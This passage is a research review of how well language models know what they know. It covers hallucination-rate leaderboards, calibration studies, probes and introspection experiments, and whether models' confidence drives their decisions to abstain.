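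Models came to know much more during 2026, but their hallucination rates didn't fall steadily. On earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboards, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher net score with an accuracy of 55%. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post, lists hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both open-weight models. This gap between models available at the same time suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on its training. Later, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% accuracy but had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

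In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models scored lower on the new version, so older scores aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so making some questions public doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

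A model with good self-knowledge can still have a high hallucination rate. The two most knowledgeable models have rates above 50%, meaning that they guess wrongly on more than half of the questions they don't get right. But out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, so about 87% of its answers are right. Suppose it knew that it had an 87% chance of being right on each of 91 questions and little chance on the other 9. It should then answer the 91 and decline the 9, and its hallucination rate would still be about 57%. A high rate can mean that a model is careless, or that it knows so much that the questions it gets wrong are mostly ones it had good reason to attempt.

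In 2025, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers for every 39 right ones, so it must have answered many questions where its chance of being right was below 50%.

The Gemini 4 models, with hallucination rates of about 4%, are at the other extreme. Neither Gemini 4 Carbon nor Gemini 4 Argon has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With so few wrong answers, they would be among the top three if they got more than about 66% of the questions right. They therefore know less than Fable 5.2 or decline more of what they know, but they give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with its 12. If a wrong answer cost as much as five right ones were worth, Fable 5.2's answers would earn 79 − 60 = 19 points, and a Gemini 4 model could beat that by getting only a third of the questions right. (Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the prompt stated such a penalty.)

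The test doesn't show how many right answers a model withholds. A rate of 4% could mean excellent self-knowledge or indiscriminate caution. To tell which, researchers would need to collect the model's best guesses on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did. The Fable models' scores may also partly reflect another model's knowledge and caution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' wider index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose answers were included in the published scores. The leaderboard lists Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback" as well.

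The leading model also varied by subject. In the 2025 tests, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, which included law, health and software engineering.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

An agent often has to estimate its chances on a task with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a program. Barkan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed on such tasks (*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*). All the models were overconfident, although most predicted their success better than chance. Newer and larger models generally didn't predict their success any better, except within the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Liu and colleagues add that familiarity with the tasks didn't improve the predictions.

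One possible reason is that high confidence in each step doesn't justify high confidence in the result. If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going right, they all go right only about 60% of the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues have data that fit this explanation. They asked models to rate their confidence in each part of a solution to a BeyondAIME problem, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each part was correct. About 89% of the parts of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct, compared with 54% of its final answers, so very high confidence was much closer to accurate for the parts. Its calibration error was 0.13 for the parts and 0.43 for the final answers.

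Models also seem to learn little from their own failures. Cash and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, found that language models had trouble adjusting their confidence to reflect how they had done, while people in the same research did not. In another study, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other, with only one side able to win. The models started out overconfident and became more certain as the debate went on, until the two sides' confidence levels couldn't both be justified.

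On some tasks, such as predicting the outcomes of American football games, commercial models were better than people at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones. But many of these experiments used fewer than 50 examples, so they are weak evidence of an advantage over people. Models can also be underconfident, as one study found on a coaching task.

### Does thinking first help?

Thinking before answering gives a model a chance to recognize that its evidence is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on SimpleQA support this, since thinking improved its confidence estimates while barely changing its accuracy. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, but calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.20 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

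Other studies point the opposite way. Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found long reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones also weakened this ability. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models did. Lu and colleagues observed that a reasoning model can reflect on a mistaken claim and become more committed to it.

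The conflict may come partly from what each study compared. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison used one model with a setting switched on and off, while a comparison between reasoning models and others also involves differences in training. The tasks also differ. On a factual question, a few lines of thinking may bring up a competing answer and lower the model's confidence, whereas a long derivation can look convincing even when its result is wrong.

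More thinking didn't noticeably change how Fable 5.2 handled what it didn't know. Artificial Analysis lists it at three effort levels, with accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% and net scores of 64, 65 and 67. These correspond to hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the differences between these rates are too small to mean anything.

### The same confidence on easy and hard questions

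Difficulty affects calibration even more clearly than thinking does. According to Liu and colleagues, smaller models are generally overconfident on all kinds of task, while larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult ones. This may be partly because a model's confidence does not fall when the questions get harder.

Wu, Liu and colleagues' results for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct show this well. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the problems in BeyondAIME are about as hard as AIME's hardest problems or harder. A model that is nearly always overconfident has an average confidence roughly equal to its accuracy plus its calibration error.

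| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59% | 33 points | 92% |
| AIME 2025 | 47% | 45 points | 92% |
| BeyondAIME | 29% | 63 points | 92% |
| SimpleQA | 6% | 82 points | 88% |

The model was about ten times as likely to be right on the easiest set as on the hardest, but its average confidence hardly changed. Within each set of mathematics problems, its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84. On SimpleQA, where it most needed to recognise what it didn't know, the AUROC was only 0.56.

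## Does a model's confidence reflect its own abilities or the question's difficulty?

A model can get good scores for self-assessment without knowing anything specific about itself. Suppose Models C and D answer the same 100 questions. Both know the answers to 50 easy ones, and neither knows the answers to 10 very obscure ones. Of the remaining 40, Model C knows 20 and Model D knows the other 20. If each model reports 100% confidence on the easy questions, 0% on the obscure ones and 50% on the rest, both are perfectly calibrated and have a type-2 AUROC of 0.90.

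But the two models give identical confidences, so their confidence can't reflect what one knows and the other doesn't. If Model C searches on all 40 disputed questions, it looks up 20 answers it already knew, and if it answers them all without searching, it gets 20 wrong. Researchers have to compare models to find out whether confidence reflects more than difficulty.

### Twenty models and a yes-or-no question

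In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities on a particular question without attempting it. The assessment must be specific to that model and go beyond any signal that all models share.

The researchers used six tests, with between 421 and 1,000 questions each. SQuAD normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question and MMLU-Pro supplies ten answer options, but the researchers withheld both. In LegalBench, the model must determine whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause. MathBench and OmniMath contain competition mathematics, and SciCode contains scientific programming tasks. For SQuAD, the researchers asked the model, "Do you think you can answer this question correctly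 without any additional information?" The model explained briefly, then answered yes or no. On every test except LegalBench, the researchers also told the model that it had answered correctly with help, and asked whether it could have done so without help.

Comparing the replies directly would be misleading because some models say "yes" much more often than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one says "yes" to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 20. The ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.25, while the *tetrachoric correlation* is 1. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each reply as showing whether a hidden continuous score is above or below the model's own threshold.

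They then used *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden scores that could explain the correlations among all the models. If one factor explains most of the variation, the models largely agree on which questions are hard and differ mainly in their thresholds. The models' right and wrong answers also had a dominant factor on the factual and legal tests, so the researchers checked whether the two factors ranked the questions similarly. The last column of the table covers only disputed questions, where between 10% and 90% of models answered "yes" and between 10% and 90% were right.

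| | Variation explained by first confidence factor | By second factor | Correlation with performance factor, all questions | Disputed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| OmniMath | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MathBench | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |

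One factor clearly dominates on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, but only barely on LegalBench. Moran and Whiting argue that the second factor is partly an artefact of models that nearly always give the same reply. They treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because the replies don't fit the method's assumptions.

Models' shared sense of difficulty predicts performance mostly by picking out questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. On SQuAD, it explains 35% of the variation in performance scores across all questions but only 5% across disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since removing the easiest and hardest questions from any test weakens correlations. However, when the researchers asked models afterwards whether they could have managed without help, the correlation on MathBench was nearly the same for all questions (0.36) as for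 disputed ones (0.34).

### Two models that disagree

*Pairwise calibration* tests whether differences in confidence between two models match differences in what they get right. Here is a hypothetical example:

| Question | Model C's reply | Model D's reply | Who answers correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored for the Netherlands? | Yes | No | Only C |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | No | Yes | Only D |
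| Which company makes the Volvo B58? | Yes | No | Only D |
| What is the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Both |

The first two questions suggest that each model's confidence partly reflects its own abilities, and the third suggests the opposite. Moran and Whiting summarise such a table with *Kendall's τ*, a correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. It is 1 if the two differences always rank the questions the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. In this example it is 0.4, and it would be 1 if Model C alone had correctly named the maker of the Volvo B58.

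The real values of τ were tiny, averaging 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its reply and its result on each question together. This left each model's confidence just as informative about its own answers but removed anything it had in common with other models' confidence. Shuffling gave much higher values on every test except MathBench, which suggests that nearly all of the information in the models' confidence is shared.

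A small positive τ needn't reflect individual self-knowledge. It can also arise when two models judge difficulty in the same way, but one knows more and says "yes" more often. On moderately hard questions, the stronger model will say "yes" and answer correctly, while the weaker one will say "no" and answer incorrectly. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every test except MathBench. This comparison used fewer pairs of models, so it could have missed a very weak signal.

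### The mathematics exception

On MathBench, the average τ was 0.072, and it stayed at about that level when the models were equally accurate. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was trained for step-by-step reasoning. These pairs had a median τ of 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect. The reasoning models often solved the problem in the explanation they wrote before replying "yes" or "no". Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a program that looked for signs such as equations, numbered steps and words like "therefore", and checked a sample by hand.

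They don't count this as self-knowledge, because a model that solves the problem is using its ability instead of assessing it. But an agent can reasonably attempt a problem to find out whether it needs a tool, if the extra computation is acceptable.

If their explanation is right and attempting a problem makes a model's confidence reflect its ability to solve it, confidence should also predict which of two reasoning models will succeed, but it didn't. Perhaps two such models mostly solve the same problems, which would leave few differences to predict.

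### What a yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting recorded one reply per question at a temperature of zero, so a model that was barely inclined to say "yes" looked the same as one that was certain. In a follow-up, they put each question 20 times to one representative model per test (two for SQuAD) and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's confidence. The average reply across all the models predicted the representative model's success better than its own confidence did in six of the seven cases, and about equally well in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.62 for its own replies and 0.75 for the average. This fits the idea that the models share a signal, but averaging many models' replies also removes noise, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge.

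The models' explanations also contained information that their replies did not reflect. On three of the six tests, a simple program predicted success better than the model's own repeated replies did, using features of the question and explanation such as length and the number of hedging words like "maybe". On LegalBench, the program's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's replies. The study shows that models' yes-or-no replies contain little individual self-knowledge, but it doesn't show whether their activations contain more.

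### Looking for private knowledge in the activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used the activations of a different model given the same question. If a model had private information about its abilities, the probes using its own activations should do better.

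Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a similar result for larger models. After training, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would be right, and also about equally good at predicting whether Llama would be right.

But Ashuach and colleagues point out that such tests can miss private knowledge. In their main experiment, which used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that detects whether Llama knows an answer can therefore usually predict whether Qwen knows it too. When they looked only at questions where exactly one of the two models was right, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's. This held for all three models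 on all three sets of factual questions, but they found no such advantage in mathematics.

The advantage was only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a comparison that added a fourth, larger model, the best probes on these models' own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on disputed TriviaQA questions, judging from the published figures. Models of this size therefore seem to encode some private information about which facts they know, but not enough to settle many of the cases where their knowledge differs.

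### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested models' knowledge of themselves more directly. They asked a model to imagine a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence to complete, and to predict a property of its response, such as the second character. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the actual prompt in a separate conversation.

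Before training, models predicted their own behaviour little better than they would have by always naming the most common result. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of task. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time after training on the same examples. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). Training on more examples didn't close the gap. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) more often than the old (21.7%), although the researchers had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

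This is good evidence that a model can use information about itself that another model lacks, but there is a less impressive explanation. In a discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptical commenter suggests that the trained models treat the question as "What is the second character of the answer to this prompt?" Binder and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, *self-simulation*, in which the model internally computes its response and then a property of that response. Self-simulation would be a silent version of what the reasoning models did on MathBench, so Moran and Whiting's definition would exclude it too.

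Predicting an answer is also different from knowing whether it is right. A model could correctly predict that it would name Memphis Depay as the goalscorer without knowing that this was wrong. An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues is more relevant here. Binder and colleagues cite it as some evidence that a model is better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model with the same training data.

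The ability that Binder and colleagues found did not extend to predicting features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training to show strong signs of introspection. Its own experiments, which controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were, found no evidence of introspection.

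### Teaching a model fictional facts

Another way to rule out general impressions of difficulty is to teach a model facts that no other model could know. Park and colleagues did this with FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. Its d'type2, the measure of how well "Yes" and "No" replies separate right from wrong answers, was only 0.20. They then trained the model to assess its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia questions, and its d'type2 on the fictional questions rose to 0.65.

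Park and colleagues conclude that the model was referring to its internal state and not just reacting to familiar subjects. The experiment rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but the model had seen half of the fictional questions during the later training and could have relied on recognising those.

More seriously, the other published figures suggest that the improvement depends on a handful of replies. After both kinds of training, the model got 48.91% of the fictional questions wrong, so always replying "No" would have given it a raw alignment of 48.91%. Its actual raw alignment was 48.97%. If every reply was a clear "Yes" or "No", these figures and the d'type2 of 0.65 can all be correct only if the model replied "Yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. The design is a good test of individual self-knowledge, but this result is weak evidence that the model has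 it.

### Would success amount to introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, *privileged access*, requires the model's report to depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second, *second-order computation*, requires the model to have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They re-examined experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection.

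In one type of experiment, researchers divide sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as Llama-3.1-8B or better, so the task can be done without access to the model's activations. When they chose groups that didn't correspond to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

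Lindsey (2025) ran the other type of experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This meets the first condition because nothing in the input reveals the injection.

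Singh and colleagues asked whether models were detecting the injection itself or just that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. They had to use open models because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B gave results similar to Claude's, but they also labelled the "obsessed" prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" in every condition.

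A general sense that something is unusual can explain these results, but not how Claude sometimes named the right concept. Singh and colleagues say only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, and that researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The experiments also use artificial disturbances, so they don't directly test whether a model can tell what it knows.

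### Features that mark a name as known

Research on models' activations has found a mechanism that affects whether they answer factual questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that split activations into a large number of *features*, many of which correspond to something people can recognise. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

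Some features were active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only for unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. When they strengthened the "known" feature for Wilson Brown, the model made up facts about him instead of declining. They had found the features in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have taught the chat model to use an existing distinction to decline.

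In Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 account, a model declines to answer by default, and features that recognise a name suppress this default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarises this account, but its own analysis breaks the refusal signal down into features for style, such as politeness, hedging and apology, and finds no feature that marks an answer as made up. The mechanism may therefore vary between models.

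If recognising a name causes a model to answer, the model will hallucinate when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. The question about the 2022 World Cup mentions the Netherlands and Argentina, which any model will recognise, whether or not it has retained Weghorst's name. A model could also decline to answer when it does know the fact. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" feature, although the model knows about Michael Jordan. The experiments provide little evidence about intermediate cases, because Ferrando and colleagues left out names about which the model got only one fact right.

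These features form a simple self-model, because they represent whether the model can recall facts about a name and they influence its behaviour. They don't amount to introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. The features respond to the name, often before the model has read the rest of the question, so they can't reflect whether it has found the fact it needs. They also affect retrieval, since strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which could stop it from retrieving something it knew.

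Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active after the whole question and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It may therefore represent uncertainty in general rather than the model's own uncertainty specifically.

Familiarity with names could explain why most of the self-knowledge in these experiments is shared and only a little is private. Famous people and places appear often in every model's training text, but models differ somewhat in which of the less famous ones they have retained. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in factual questions, without the rest of the sentence, accounted for much of their probes' success. They suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure,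 which would explain why another model's activations were just as useful for mathematics.

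## Does a model's confidence decide whether it answers?

Ferrando and colleagues showed that a feature that marks a name as known can make a model answer. The model's confidence in its particular answer would be a better guide to whether it should answer, if the model used it. Three studies from 2026 examine whether models do, and their results seem to disagree. In one, GPT-4o's confidence predicted which questions it declined. In another, ten models kept answering hard questions even when the penalty for a wrong answer was up to a hundred times the reward for a right one. In the third, models' stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

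### Which questions does a model decline?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. Each question had four options: the correct answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who won a 2010 engineering award, the options were three people and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave that option, after temperature scaling.

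In the second phase, the researchers asked the same 1,000 questions again, with a fifth option to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the confidence in the first phase:

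P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − t)/s)).

Here c is the confidence and t is the model's *implicit threshold*, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. A small s means that the model switches abruptly at the threshold, and a large s means that it switches gradually. For GPT-4o, t was about 77% and s about 20 percentage points. (The coefficients that the paper prints for its simplest curve would put t at 56%, while those for its fullest version give 77%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

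Confidence predicted abstention much better than anything else the researchers tried. They used a *pseudo-R²*, which is 0 if a predictor adds nothing and 1 if it predicts every decision perfectly. It was 0.106 for confidence, 0.019 for the difficulty of the question, 0.017 for ten features of its wording and topic, and 0.005 for how closely it matched text from Wikipedia. But 0.106 is still low, and confidence was compared with some weak measures. For example, the program found no usable Wikipedia text for 32% of the questions.

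The difficulty score was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o chose the right answer, with the options in a different order each time. For GPT-4o, this score roughly measures p, its real chance of being right. Its abstentions followed its confidence at the time much more closely than they followed p. We would expect this if the decision boundary depends on the model's estimate of its knowledge and that estimate is often inaccurate.

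Confidence also predicted abstention in three other models, although some abstained far more often than others. In the table, the accuracy on answered questions is calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers.

| | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained | Accuracy when it chose to answer | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
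| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, even though the prompt encouraged it to abstain. This was reasonable, since there were so few abstentions to explain, but it means the findings describe only models that abstain when a prompt encourages them to.

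### A good signal, poorly used

Kumaran and colleagues report a high AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. Yet the model abstained on more than half of the questions and raised its accuracy only from 64% to 69%. If the evidence for right and wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have raised accuracy to about 94%.

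The 0.90 may be too high. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives 0.74 for the same model on the same kind of test, with the same accuracy and scaling temperature. For Gemma 3 27B, the two papers give 0.81 and 0.62. The higher figures may come from counting each of the four options as a separate prediction, which would make the task easier because any model can rule out "Golden Gate". But even with an AUROC of 0.74, choosing well which questions to answer would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 82%.

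Most of the loss comes from how gradually the model switches. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o abstains about a third of the time when its confidence is 90%, and still answers about a fifth of the time when its confidence is 50%. If its answers had stayed the same in both phases, it would have withheld 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. (This is only approximate, because the option it preferred changed on 18% of the questions once it could abstain.)

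The test format may also have made confidence harder to use, since the model had to choose an answer and decide whether to give it with the same single token. In Kumaran's later experiment, GPT-4o first answered, then saw the question again with its answer and decided whether to send that answer to a user. It withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones, so about 80% of the answers it sent were right. With an AUROC of 0.74, the best possible selection of the same number of answers would have been about 86% right. GPT-4o was still too cautious, but it was much better than in the earlier test at choosing which answers to withhold.

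### Turning confidence up and down

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation steering*, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations while it runs and observing how its behaviour changes. They used Gemma 3 27B because they had access to its activations.

To find the pattern, the researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. The researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this pattern to the model's activations should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so.

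Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the 500 test questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was largest when the researchers steered the model about halfway through its 62 layers, the successive stages in which it processes text.

The researchers also used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how steering produced this effect. They attributed 67% of it to probability shifting between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence translates into abstention. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

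This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Gemma always chose the most probable option and so abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than every answer. Shifting probability between the fifth option and the answers is therefore almost the same as changing the decision. Kumaran and colleagues argue that probabilities measured while a model can abstain already contain its decision, so they used first-phase confidence in their other analyses. The steering pattern came from the second phase, so it may reflect an inclination to abstain rather than an estimate of how likely the model is to be right.

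The accuracy figures also leave room for doubt. Lowering a model's confidence in every answer should have the same effect as raising its threshold for answering, so that it gives only the answers it was surest of. But when steering reduced the share of questions Gemma answered from 93% to 33.5%, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 54% to 59%.

### Telling the model its threshold

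In the last phase, the prompt gave the threshold as a number, T, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model had to privately estimate the probability that its answer was right and give the answer only if that probability was above T%. Otherwise, it had to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help.

GPT-4o abstained more often as T, the number in the prompt, rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as strongly as T did. Adding confidence as a predictor alongside T raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. So the model combined T with some signal of its own, without any outside program comparing the two.

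However, GPT-4o combined its confidence with the threshold T inaccurately. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when T passes 80. At that confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when T was 46, and Gemma when T was 54. DeepSeek reached this point at 76, close to the correct value, but it switched even more gradually than GPT-4o. Raising T by 10 points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about one percentage point.

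Gemma's result also depended on which prompt the researchers chose. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, and T had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Thirteen made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions when T was 100, and the researchers used one that made it abstain on every question. The original prompt and the chosen one give the same instructions in nearly the same order.

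Choosing the prompt this way is acceptable for studying how Gemma abstains when it does, but the result is not evidence that Gemma follows a threshold regardless of how a user phrases it. Confidence also contributed little to Gemma's decisions in this phase. Adding it to T as a predictor raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

### Penalties that hardly change anything

Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave models the payoffs and left them to work out the threshold. The prompt used the scoring system described earlier, with a penalty λ of up to 100 for wrong answers. They tested ten models on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields).

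As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the share of questions on which they abstained hardly changed either, even though a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty, λ, is 10, and at least 99% confident when λ is 100.

The table shows averages for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so at λ = 10 a score of −0.52 is a loss of about 5.7 points per question.

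| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that follow the threshold rule | Actual score | Score if the rule decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The last column shows how each model would have done if a program had compared the model's stated confidence with the right threshold and decided whether to answer. All ten models would have done better, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models fail to act on what they know about their own uncertainty.

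But all ten would have scored below 0 even with the ideal rule, while a model that abstained on every question would score 0. The rule loses points because it treats the stated confidence as accurate. The invented Model A lost 48 points for the same reason when λ was 8.

We can therefore divide each model's loss into the part that following the rule would have recovered and the part due to bad calibration. The first part is about two thirds of the loss for Gemini 3 Flash, a little over half for Qwen3-Next-Think and nearly all of it for GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, so under the rule it would have abstained almost every time, and its result doesn't mean that its confidence was informative.

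The balance is different on easier tests. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the rule would have raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.18 to just above 0, so almost all of its loss came from its decisions. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher by ignoring its stated confidence, which was far too low.

The prompt may explain some of the failure to abstain. It listed the payoffs, followed by the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words and state your confidence level." A model that follows this instruction literally has to answer. The researchers also tried a version with an instruction to abstain if the model wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but that version still included the request for a best answer.

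Such details of wording may matter, because GPT-5 mini abstained on most questions when Zong and colleagues' prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. In the experiment with penalties, the same model followed the threshold rule on only 26% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam when λ was 10 or more, although its average confidence was 67%. The two experiments also used different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone, but GPT-5 mini was clearly capable of abstaining.

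### What does a stated confidence measure?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its real estimate of being right. Kumaran tested this by measuring how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates the answers a model later gives from those it withholds.

The model first answered without being told that it could later abstain. In a separate conversation, it was given its answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right, using either one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. In another conversation, it was given the answer without the rating and decided whether to send it to a user or abstain.

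The table shows AUROCs on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA for four models that answered without reasoning first. The stated confidence is the version with labels.

| | Stated confidence: right or wrong? | Stated confidence: sent or withheld? | Token probability: right or wrong? | Token probability: sent or withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
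| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
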